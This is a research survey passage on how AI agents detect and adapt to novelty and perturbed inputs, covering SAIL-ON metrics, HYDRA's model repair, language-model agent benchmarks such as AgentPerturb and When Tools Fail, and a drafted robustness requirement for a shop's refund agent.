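Ordinary accuracy is a misleading measure of novelty detection. If a trial has 10 normal tasks followed by 90 altered ones, an agent that reports novelty on every task is right 90% of the time. SAIL-ON instead counted correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports a change at some point after it happens and never before, so an agent that always reports novelty gets no credit.

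The rule is severe in long trials. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each normal task, and the change comes after 50 of them, the agent avoids a false alarm in only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of trials. Another measure counts how many altered tasks go by before the agent detects the change, but only in correctly detected trials, so an agent that notices a few obvious changes immediately and misses all the others would look fast.

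Two scores measure how well an agent copes with the change. Let $P_\alpha$ be the performance of the agent under test and $P_\beta$ that of the baseline agent. Novelty reaction performance and performance task improvement are

$$\mathrm{NRP}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\mathrm{post}}}{P_{\beta,\mathrm{pre}}},\qquad \mathrm{PTI}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\mathrm{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\mathrm{post}}+P_{\beta,\mathrm{post}}}$$

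where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the change. Suppose the baseline agent scores 0.90 before the change and 0.36 after it, while the agent under test scores 0.72 after it. The reaction score is $0.72/0.90=0.80$, so the agent performs at 80% of the level that was normal before. The improvement score is $0.72/(0.72+0.36)=0.67$, where 0.5 would mean that the two agents did equally well after the change.

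The two scores should be read together. If the baseline falls to 0.01 and the agent under test to 0.03, the improvement score is 0.75, higher than in the example, though both agents have become almost useless. The reaction score would show this because it would be only 0.03. But the reaction score also penalizes an agent for any change that makes the task harder for every agent, whereas regret would not.

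SAIL-ON also computed both scores for the first 10% of altered tasks, and the improvement score for the last 10%. The early scores are the closest the programme came to measuring tolerance, because the agent has had little time to adapt. Published reaction scores are not always comparable, because Pinto and colleagues define the score differently, as the agent's later performance divided by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance. Their formula gives 0.44 for the same example, where 0.5 means full recovery.

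### HYDRA: repairing a model of the world

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, give detailed results for HYDRA, an agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment. After each attempt at a task, HYDRA simulates its plan again and compares the prediction with what happened. For a run with $n$ observed states $s_i$ and predicted states $\hat s_i$, the inconsistency score is

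$$C=\frac1n\sum_i\gamma^i\,\|s_i-\hat s_i\|.$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight because small errors in sensing and rounding build up over a run. The designers set the threshold for each domain by hand. In a three-dimensional version of CartPole, where the model is nearly exact, the threshold is 0.009. Their model of Science Birds, the Angry Birds clone, is much rougher, so they used a different score and set a high threshold. They also made HYDRA wait to respond until a monitor had exceeded its threshold in more than three episodes in a row, which prevents some false alarms but delays every response.

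When the score exceeds the threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair. It can change only certain numbers in the model, such as the cart's mass or the strength of gravity, each in steps of a fixed size. It tries a step, simulates the last plan again, and checks whether the prediction now fits better. It then continues from the most promising changes, preferring small repairs. After the researchers made the cart ten times heavier, one repair raised the modelled mass from 1 to 10 and brought the inconsistency below the threshold. The search took 19 seconds, or 1.3 seconds if HYDRA could change only one number per repair.

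| Change | Immediate effect | What HYDRA did next |
|---|---|---|
| Cart ten times heavier | Fell to about 40% of the full score | Recovered almost fully in as few as six episodes |
| Push twice as strong | Fell by 80–90% | Recovered fully within a couple of episodes |
| Gravity raised from 9.8 to 20 | No significant drop | Attempted no repair |
| Gravity raised to 40 | Slightly worse than at 20 | Attempted one repair in 30% of trials |
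| Gravity raised to 80 | Lost control of the cart | Kept attempting repairs, without success |
| Stronger gravity in Science Birds | Large drop | Recovered about 20 episodes after the change |

For comparison, a deep Q-learning agent fell to about 20% of the full score when the cart became heavier. It kept training, but had recovered to only about 40% after 300 episodes. HYDRA needed less experience because it could correct one number and leave the rest of its model unchanged.

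The result for stronger pushes seems surprising given the earlier CartPole experiment by Boult and colleagues, in which changes in push strength barely mattered. Their agent chose a new push every 0.02 seconds by looking one step ahead. HYDRA's planner produces 200-step plans, over which the effects of an error in the assumed force can accumulate, and this may explain much of the difference. If so, an agent that checks its situation more often may need less adaptation.

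HYDRA could also adapt wrongly. After the push became four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes repaired its model incorrectly based on one episode, then corrected it when later episodes contradicted the repair. Entropy minimisation has no such check because it measures the network's confidence, not whether its predictions came true.

One of HYDRA's adaptations needed almost no understanding. In some Science Birds levels, hitting the lower pig first made a platform collapse, and the debris then shielded the upper pig. After this kind of failure, HYDRA moves the first target on its list to the end. This rule raised its win rate in the altered games from zero to about half, which was also about how often it could hit the upper pig.

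HYDRA's designers ran these experiments themselves and chose changes that they expected it to handle, so the results are weaker evidence of tolerance to surprises than a test behind SAIL-ON's firewall would be. The list of repairable numbers also limits what HYDRA can learn. Its Science Birds model had three, and a new rule of the game might not correspond to any of them.

### Agents that learn new rules and skills

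Coltrane, another SAIL-ON agent, takes a less restricted approach to repair. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (*Coltrane*, 2025) designed it to work out quickly, from limited observations, what has changed. According to Holder and colleagues, the agent writes small changes to its model as short programs, weighs them by probability, and looks for the smallest change that explains its observations. It then searches over possible moves to find new rules of thumb for planning in the changed world. Its designers demonstrated it on Monopoly and on ViZDoom, a first-person shooter. The programs can express new rules as well as new numerical values, but only within the language that the designers provide.

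Several agents worked in PolyCraft, a version of Minecraft in which the goal is to make a pogo stick. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, describe one that uses logic to predict the result of each action and treats a wrong prediction as a sign of novelty. When an unfamiliar axe appears, the agent can infer from existing rules that the axe is a material object, and may guess that the axe can be picked up. It has to experiment to find out that the axe breaks otherwise unbreakable materials. A third party ran the larger of the agent's two evaluations to reduce bias.

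In RAPid-Learn, Goel and colleagues combine planning with learning by trial and error. Suppose the agent can no longer get rubber from an ordinary tree and has to place a tap beside a new kind of tree. Its usual step for extracting rubber fails, so it pauses the plan and practises from that point, favouring new actions and the action that just failed. It stops practising when it reaches a state from which the rest of the old plan would work. It stores the new skill under the name of the failed step, for use the next time that step fails. RAPid-Learn needed less experience than methods that transferred a previously learned policy to the new task.

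Because RAPid-Learn starts only when a step fails, it can miss changes that would let the agent do better. In one HYDRA experiment, each tree began to yield more wood. No step failed, but HYDRA counted more logs than its model predicted, updated the model after one episode, and raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000 by cutting fewer trees. Learning by trial and error also requires an environment where errors do little harm. The shop could lose money if its refund agent tried to discover the new payment field by sending random payments to customers.

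### NovPhy and the comparison with people

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested whether people adapt better than agents to changes in physics. They applied eight novelties, one for each type in the hierarchy, to five situations in Angry Birds, in which the player had to apply one force, apply several forces, or make objects roll, fall or slide. This gave 40 kinds of altered task, each with a normal counterpart. They tested human players and 11 agents, including three designed to adapt and one that acted at random.

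People did far better than the agents and generally adapted faster. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks got much worse under novelty. Holder and colleagues still describe people as superior in their 2025 review, but the agents in this test date from 2023 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Humans also bring broader experience to the comparison than agents do. A person who has never seen a slippery block in Angry Birds has still walked on ice, so the change is less novel to that person than to an agent that has only played the game. The performance gap therefore reflects breadth of experience as well as skill at adapting, though human performance is no less useful as a target.

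NovPhy tests adaptation more than tolerance. Gamage and colleagues designed each altered task so that every solution involves the novelty and differs from the solution to the normal version. An agent that repeats its old actions will therefore fail, even if it would cope well with harmless changes. They point out that this also makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working.

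### Why better detection did not ensure better performance

Across SAIL-ON's evaluations, performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and HYDRA's results help to explain why. The agent kept balancing the pole when gravity doubled, without repairing its model. In Science Birds, it mistook a new orange bird for a familiar red one but could still play.

An agent can also detect a change that it cannot adapt to. When gravity reached 80, HYDRA kept detecting a mismatch and trying new repairs, but no repair could make the cart controllable. Holder and colleagues conclude that designers have to balance resources between detecting a change and coping with it.

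More surprisingly, characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it, even though it was the second of Senator's four steps. The kind of description probably matters. In the final phase, agents had to describe novelties in terms of the hierarchy, and a label such as "environment" does not identify which number in a model is wrong. HYDRA's repair of the cart's mass is also a characterisation, but its planner can use it directly.

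The programme also found a large difference between agents that act and systems that only classify. An agent in a game can run an experiment and see the result, while an image classifier has to request labels. The refund agent falls between the two, because it can safely look up a customer's payments in the ledger but cannot safely make a payment to see what happens.

Hiding the novelties in SAIL-ON made its tests more realistic, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the results hard for peer reviewers to verify.

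### Evidence from language-model agents

The work of Singh and colleagues on command-line tasks offers a newer test of which step fails. They ran seven language models on ordinary tasks and on versions with a hidden change, such as a directory that had become read-only. On their main set of 140 task pairs, average success fell from 84% to 53%. They then repeated the altered tasks with one addition, a statement in the instructions of exactly what had changed, without advice on what to do about it. They measured the share of the loss that this recovered:

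$$\rho=\frac{P_{\text{disclosed}}-P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}}-P_{\text{novel}}}.$$

The average was 72%, and it ranged from 59% to 82% across the models. An exact description of the change therefore helped, unlike the characterisations in SAIL-ON. For the shop, the easiest way to adapt may be to note in the agent's instructions that `refunded_amount` is now `credit_issued`. This works only for changes that someone knows about and remembers to report.

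When the change was hidden, models often noticed that something was wrong, but some were much less able to find the cause and adapt. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem in 81% and 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 79% of runs and revised its strategy in 78%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55% and 47%. Weaker models more often retried the approach that had just failed. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.5 because the researchers kept only altered tasks that it had solved at least once, and also used it to judge the runs.

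Developers can train for this kind of adaptation before deployment. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on different mixtures of 8,000 tasks each, and tested it on tasks that were in none of the mixtures.

| Training | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
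| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the model stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training on ordinary tasks made the model more capable but widened the gap in success between ordinary and altered tasks from 29 to 46 percentage points. Including altered tasks in training more than doubled success on them and lowered success elsewhere almost not at all. In the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding it for particular patterns of these labels added at most one point, and one such reward lowered success on altered tasks to 25.1%.

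The same program generated the changes for training and testing, so the test tasks were new but the kinds of change were probably not. On a harder benchmark with tasks altered by the same program, the paired training raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The experiment shows that models can learn to look for a cause and try something else, but it provides less evidence about kinds of change not included in training.

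### When detection still matters

Detection matters most when no available action is good enough. If a fault blanks the refund field in every record, no policy, however tolerant, can recover the missing figures, but a detector can prevent errors by passing the cases to staff. Detection is also more useful when a mistake would be expensive or irreversible, because a false alarm is minor by comparison.

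Detecting novelty also matters for adaptation, since an agent that has not detected a change in its environment has no reason to stop relying on what it learned before. The calendar agents that kept writing `attendees` had learned the old interface well. Detecting the change in the tool definition could have prompted them to discard that experience.

HYDRA's monitor for unknown objects checks the scene before the agent acts, so in principle it can stop a harmful action. Its other two monitors compare predictions with outcomes, so they can raise an alarm only after the agent has acted. One of them predicts the reward for each shot in Science Birds and measures how far the actual reward differs. Mohan and colleagues tested how well this monitor separated altered from normal shots, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the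 birds, between 0.76 and 0.87 for three other changes, and between 0.53 and 0.55 for the remaining five, which included a new type of block and a storm that pushed the birds.

A monitor of this kind ignores many harmless changes, such as a new field for the colour of the packaging. For the refund agent, it might compare the total paid on each order with the price of the goods. After the renaming, it would not flag the new label, but it would flag the first customer whose refunds exceeded the price of the coat. That customer would already have the money if the check ran after payment, but the agent could stop before paying if the check ran on the proposed payment and used the ledger instead of the altered record.

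## How language-model agents perform under perturbed inputs

Changes can mislead the refund agent in several places, and a check on proposed payments covers only one of them. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues distinguish four channels through which a language-model agent receives information: the user's request, the procedures it should follow, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of its tools. Other benchmarks alter a fifth, the results its tools return. The table gives examples from the shop.

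| Channel | Meaning preserved | Information removed | Information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer asks for "my money back" instead of "a refund" | The customer leaves out the order number | The customer gives the wrong order number |
| Procedures | The policy lists its rules in a new order | The policy no longer mentions the 30-day limit | The policy gives the limit as 90 days |
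| Carried-over context | A summary describes the last conversation in other words | The summary omits an earlier £20 refund | The summary assigns that refund to another order |
| Tool descriptions | The payment field has a new name, which the description gives | The description leaves out a required field | The description asks for pounds, but the tool expects pence |
| Tool results | `refunded_amount` becomes `credit_issued` | The field is blank | The field shows zero after a £20 refund |

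The agent still has every fact it needs after a change to the input that preserves meaning, but it may need to look elsewhere for the truth if information is missing or false. The benchmarks in this section therefore try to keep every altered task solvable. Many of them also add irrelevant text, which makes the facts harder to find.

### Paraphrases, faults and changed interfaces

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the airline tasks, agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

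They ran every task five times without changes, then applied three kinds of perturbation. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. A program made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example with an authentication error. Another program changed the naming conventions and data formats of the tool interfaces. For each kind of perturbation, the score is the clipped accuracy ratio

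$$R=\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original tasks and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the altered ones. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

Most models scored close to the maximum of 1 under faults and changed interfaces, but their scores on paraphrases varied widely. The newest models generally handled paraphrases somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive, because the models coped with real technical failures but not with superficial changes of wording.

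The faults may have been easy to overcome. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, an agent that retries each failed call once succeeds on 96% of calls. An agent can also see from an error message that something went wrong, whereas nothing marks a paraphrase as unusual. The researchers point out that they tested only some of the faults and interface changes that deployed agents face.

The three perturbations were probably not novel to the models, because internet text contains many paraphrases, error messages and naming conventions. They were new mainly relative to the benchmarks' original tasks. Those original tasks might even have given the models an unusual advantage, since both benchmarks are public. A model trained on their exact wording could lose accuracy on a paraphrase because it no longer recognised the task.

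*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also found that rewording requests lowers success, and tested rewording together with tool failures. The benchmark checks the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so an agent may take a different route to the same result. The success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests were reworded and also contained distractions and corrections, and to 84.0% when tools failed as well.

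Gupta also compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. The review step therefore didn't help here, but the test covered only 20 tasks and two older models, with two runs per setting. Gupta's ranking of faults is even less certain. Rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, did the most damage, but the agents still passed 75 of 80 trials, compared with 79 of 80 when calls timed out.

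### What an accuracy ratio leaves out

An agent can have an accuracy ratio of 1 even though the perturbation changed many of its results. Suppose the refund agent handles 80 of 100 cases correctly with the old field names and 80 with the new ones. It may have got 12 cases wrong that it used to get right, and 12 right that it used to get wrong. The customers in the first 12 cases no longer receive the correct refund, so the agent fails under a definition of tolerance that limits regret in every case.

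Comparing results case by case would reveal these changes, but some may be due to chance, because language-model agents can give different results on identical inputs. If the agent has an 80% chance of success on every case, regardless of the field names, then about 16 of 100 cases will switch from success to failure between two runs ($0.8\times0.2$), and about 16 will switch the other way. The 12 switches in each direction would then be no evidence that the field names have any effect.

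*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested programming agents on code rewritten to look different but behave identically. It points out that if an agent succeeds once on the original code and fails once on the rewritten version, this does not establish that the rewriting caused the failure.

Repeated runs help to distinguish the effect of an altered input from chance. If an agent succeeds on a task in all five original runs and fails in all five altered ones, chance is an unlikely cause. If the alteration had no effect, this pattern would be most likely for a task with a 50% success rate, and even then its probability would be $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

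Rabanser and colleagues used their five unaltered runs to measure this variation. If the agent succeeds on task $t$ in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs, the task's consistency is $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all models, so an agent often succeeded on a task in one run and failed it in another without any perturbation. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

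Clipping the ratio at 1 can also make chance variation look like a loss. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, but chance moves one model's ratio to 0.9 and another's to 1.1. Their average is 1 before clipping and 0.95 after it. The ratio is also 0.8 for both a drop from 90% to 72% and a drop from 10% to 8%, although the first affects nine times as many cases.

### AgentPerturb: missing, redundant and incorrect information

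Xu and colleagues altered each of their four channels by removing information, adding irrelevant material or making something incorrect, which gives 12 perturbation families. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon requires agents to use several software applications. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and once in each of the 12 altered forms, for a total of 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark.

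One language model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each changed only one channel, kept the same goal, and left the task solvable. When a request lacked necessary information, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

The table lists the models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The other columns give each model's score before and after perturbation, with the relative degradation in brackets.

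| Model | Capability | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
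| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |
| Average | | 70.3 → 55.0 (21.8%) | 25.0 → 18.4 (26.4%) |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks under perturbation. The average drop was 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, although the Toolathlon drop was larger as a share of the original score.

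More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by only one point in capability, and they lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents. A model's robustness rank on one benchmark also barely predicted its rank on the other. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* similarly found that a model that was robust in one codebase, or with one set of supporting software, was sometimes the most brittle in another.

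The most harmful perturbations also differed between the benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures did the most damage of the four channels, and redundant information did more damage than missing or incorrect information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful. These comparisons cover only the five models with complete results for each family.

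Xu and colleagues also measured whether different perturbation families harmed the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 between families that altered the same channel, 0.37 between families that shared only a type, and 0.39 between families that shared neither. An agent's performance with an outdated policy therefore predicts only roughly how it will perform with a missing rule, and predicts its performance with a misleading tool description almost as well.

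### Computing costs

A perturbation can also make an agent use more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when it succeeds. Xu and colleagues analysed token use for only one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Under perturbation, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median number of tokens per successful run hardly changed, so the increase in the average came from a few very long runs.

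In one run, the notes carried over from earlier work named a search tool that didn't exist and the wrong tool for reading documents. They also included an instruction to check the real tool definitions. The agent instead guessed at argument formats until a call worked on the sixth step. In the unperturbed run, it had made the same call on the second step. Repeated guessing like this could delay a refund and raise the shop's computing costs, even if the customer eventually gets the right amount.

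### Why the results differ, and what 25 tasks can establish

AgentPerturb reports losses, while the study by Rabanser and colleagues reports near-perfect scores for changed interfaces, probably largely because the perturbations differ. Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of information but kept its meaning, while many of the AgentPerturb edits remove a necessary fact or replace it with something false.

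Xu and colleagues also instructed the model that wrote their edits to mislead a careless agent but not a careful one, and to leave no sign of tampering. Accidental changes aren't designed to mislead, so the average loss isn't an estimate of what a typical software update would cause. The tasks, models and supporting software differed too. Errors have more chances to compound in long tasks, and irrelevant text may affect an agent that has to find one rule in a long policy document more than an agent with a short instruction.

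Redundant information hurt performance the most on APEX-Agents, so falsehood cannot explain all of the damage. However, some redundant edits were more confusing than the word "redundant" suggests. One left an obsolete review procedure beside the current policy, and an agent could easily follow the wrong one.

Each model ran the 25 original Toolathlon tasks once, so a single task changes its original score by four points. GLM-5.2 solved four tasks, for a score of 16, and scored 7.1 under perturbation, a loss of 55.6%. If it had solved only three, the same perturbed score would have been a loss of 41%. The 300 altered runs don't remove this uncertainty, because they use versions of the same 25 tasks. The researchers chose tasks for which they could complete all the runs within their computing budget, so the tasks aren't a random sample.

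All ten models did worse on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that these perturbations lower performance. The results are much weaker evidence about which of two models with similar losses is more robust, and weaker still about the effects of individual kinds of edit. For example, rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 points, a net loss of four tasks out of 19, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 points, a net loss of one task out of 23.

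The models had probably encountered most of these kinds of perturbation before, since people leave facts out of requests and companies keep outdated policies on file. The combination of a particular error with a particular task may have been new to them. The benchmark cannot distinguish a model that has never encountered such errors from one that has encountered many and still handles them badly.

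### Error messages and plausible wrong results

An agent is more likely to recover when a tool reports an error than when it returns a believable wrong answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with nine models, 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. They made a tool on the agent's path fail either openly, with an error such as "404", or silently, with a correctly formatted but wrong result, such as a negative stock count. The failure either disappeared after the first call or lasted for the rest of the task.

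The researchers warned agents beforehand that tools might fail. They counted an agent as having recovered if it retried after a temporary failure, found another tool after a permanent one, or stopped when no alternative existed. The table gives the average share of failures from which agents recovered.

| Duration | Error message | Plausible wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4% | 27.7% |
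| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Calling the tool again corrects a temporary failure, whether silent or open, but after a silent failure the agent has no obvious reason to call it again. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of software repairs, cites a similar result by Kraishan, in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

The results for rewritten tool descriptions in AgentPerturb fit this pattern, though the sample was very small. An agent that relies on a false description can carry on without warning, whereas one that calls a missing tool gets an error. In the shop, a payment tool that rejects an unknown field is therefore safer than one that ignores it.

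The table may also explain why two other studies conflict. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found that tool failures did more damage than any other kind of noise, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled faults well. The failures in AgentNoiseBench include unavailable tools and services, which a retry may not fix. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents recovered from open failures less than half as often when the failure was permanent.

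Wang and colleagues added noise to either user messages or tool results, and accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Tool noise was more harmful. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% with noisy user messages and to 61% with noisy tool results. The researchers suggest that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means, but cannot infer what a database contains. Contradictory requests did more harm than ambiguous ones, and noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the start or end.

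The categories of noise were taken from logs of real conversations and limited to those that were both common and harmful to performance. They are therefore unlikely to be novel to models trained on large amounts of human conversation. The program that generated the noise was then tuned to reduce the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. As with AgentPerturb, the average drop in performance measures the effect of unusually harmful examples of familiar problems.

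Wang and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before answering are not more robust, and report that such models sometimes invent explanations for irrelevant or false information. But in some of their tests of tool noise on τ²-bench, models lost less of their score with reasoning switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without it, and GLM-4.6 lost 25% with reasoning and 35% without it.

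General improvements in models may help less with recovery from failures than with ordinary tasks. Among six models with downloadable weights, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on ordinary tasks but only 4.9 in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training methods.

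### Whether agents notice altered inputs

AgentPerturb reports an audit of 30 failed runs, 27 of which showed no sign that the agent questioned the altered information. All 30 runs came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the largest loss on APEX-Agents, and they covered only 13 tasks. In 13 runs, the agent's first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value, which it then carried into its later reasoning and its answer. In others, it invented an identifier, wrote faulty code, left out a requirement or reached the opposite conclusion from the one the evidence supported. The agent never attributed a problem to an altered instruction, context or tool in any of the 30 runs.

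One example involves a company that plans to buy another. The agent had to calculate how much value the purchase would add, using the formula

$$(X-Y)\times Z$$

where $X$ is the multiple of earnings at which investors value the buyer, $Y$ is the multiple it pays for the target, and $Z$ is the target's earnings. With $X=17.1$, $Y=4.5$ and $Z=466$ million dollars, the answer is 5,871.6 million dollars. Xu and colleagues deleted $X$ from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, although the figure still appeared twice in the slides that the agent could read.

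The agent searched the slides only for the earnings figure that its notes mentioned. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price, not the value added. The user's request had mentioned the buyer's multiple, but the agent dismissed that part as irrelevant. It could also have asked the user for the missing figure. The refund agent would make a similar mistake if it didn't open the order record and relied on a summary that omitted an earlier refund.

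These findings appear to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 recognised a problem in 81% of runs on altered command-line tasks. Their alterations made the original solution fail, and a failed command often produces an error message. The audit also covered only failures, so it excluded any runs in which the agent noticed the alteration and recovered.

### Warnings, automatic checks and training

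The simplest remedy tested is to warn the agent that tools might fail and explain how to recover. When Zhu and colleagues added these instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under temporary silent failures rose from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 28%, but MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Even with the warning, Gemini's success rate was well below its 71% on ordinary tasks.

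The researchers used the warning only in tasks with failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warned agent would also distrust correct results. The agent also learns from the warning what kind of problem to expect, so the results are less useful as evidence about tolerance to changes that nobody has anticipated.

Automatic checks can catch many of the failures that occur when tool interfaces change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with renamed fields, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. They then added a program that repaired faulty tool calls at run time, without access to the correct answers or any retraining of the model. It corrected failures that the changes had caused. A validator could detect 20 of the 22 remaining failures on one set of tasks and all 45 on another. The main obstacle to repair was calls that didn't name a tool.

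Such a validator would catch the calendar agent's use of `attendees` where the tool definition lists `guests`, but it would miss a refund of 40 pence instead of £40 if both amounts were in a valid format.

Training can make agents less dependent on familiar interfaces, and the method seems to matter. Lv and colleagues compared a model trained on examples of correct behaviour with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When the available tools changed, the model trained on examples tended to keep calling the old ones, while the other could sometimes use the new ones straight away. They also tested a small format change, renaming the label `args` in a tool call to `arguments`. Both words would have been familiar from the models' general training, so only the use of `arguments` in this position could have been new.

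In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on a mixture of ordinary and noisy tasks. Training began without noise. Whenever the gap in success rate between ordinary and noisy attempts fell below five percentage points, the program made the noise harder and added it to more attempts, up to half of them. The table gives success rates for one model, Qwen3-32B, on customer-service tasks for a shop.

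| Training | Ordinary tasks | Noisy tasks | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.1% | 31.1% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 58.6% | 37.7% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning with noise | 60.3% | 43.2% | 28% |

Ordinary training raised both success rates but left the relative loss almost unchanged. Training with noise reduced the loss and slightly improved performance on ordinary tasks. Mixing noisy and ordinary tasks in training was important. In a separate test of a smaller model on noisy food-delivery tasks, success was 21.5% after training on the mixture, 16.0% after training without noise and 13.3% after training with noise in every attempt.

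The test noise closely resembled the training noise. Chen and colleagues tested on AgentNoiseBench, which several of them helped create. They trained on ambiguous, contradictory and redundant requests, and on failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant tool results, all of which also appear in the benchmark. Only two kinds of user noise in the benchmark, changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge, are missing from their list of training noise. Separate results for those two would have provided a small test on kinds of noise not used in training, but the published scores combine them with the rest.

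## Writing and checking the requirement

A requirement that people can check has to state which conditions are normal and which perturbation families the agent must tolerate. It also needs limits on average and single losses, a rule for conditions outside those limits, and the evidence that will count as proof. If the shop asked a supplier only for a refund agent that "copes with unexpected changes", neither side could tell whether an agent met that request.

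### A draft for the refund agent

The draft assumes the shop processes 1,000 refunds a day and that its staff can handle 150 of them by hand. These numbers are illustrative, and another shop would set them based on its own costs.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions | The agent pays refunds of up to £100, in pounds, on orders from the past year. Records, policy and tools have the formats in use on the day of approval. |
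| Perturbation families | The agent must tolerate renamed, reordered or added fields in order records, reworded requests, tool errors of up to ten minutes, and renamed fields in the payment tool if its description gives the new names. It must also tolerate two families that the testers keep secret. In every altered case, the agent must be able to find out the correct refund. |
| Permitted loss | In each family, the agent pays within £1 of the correct refund in at least 98% of cases. |
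| Severity limit | No payment exceeds £100, and total refunds on an order never exceed its price. A program outside the agent checks both limits against the payment ledger before any money leaves. |
| Outside these conditions | If a fact is missing, or the record disagrees with the ledger, the agent pays nothing, tells the customer to expect a delay and passes the case to staff. If more than 150 cases a day reach staff, the shop calls in extra people and warns customers. |
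| Evidence | Testers run 300 independent altered cases per family and accept at most one failure. They repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or policy change. |

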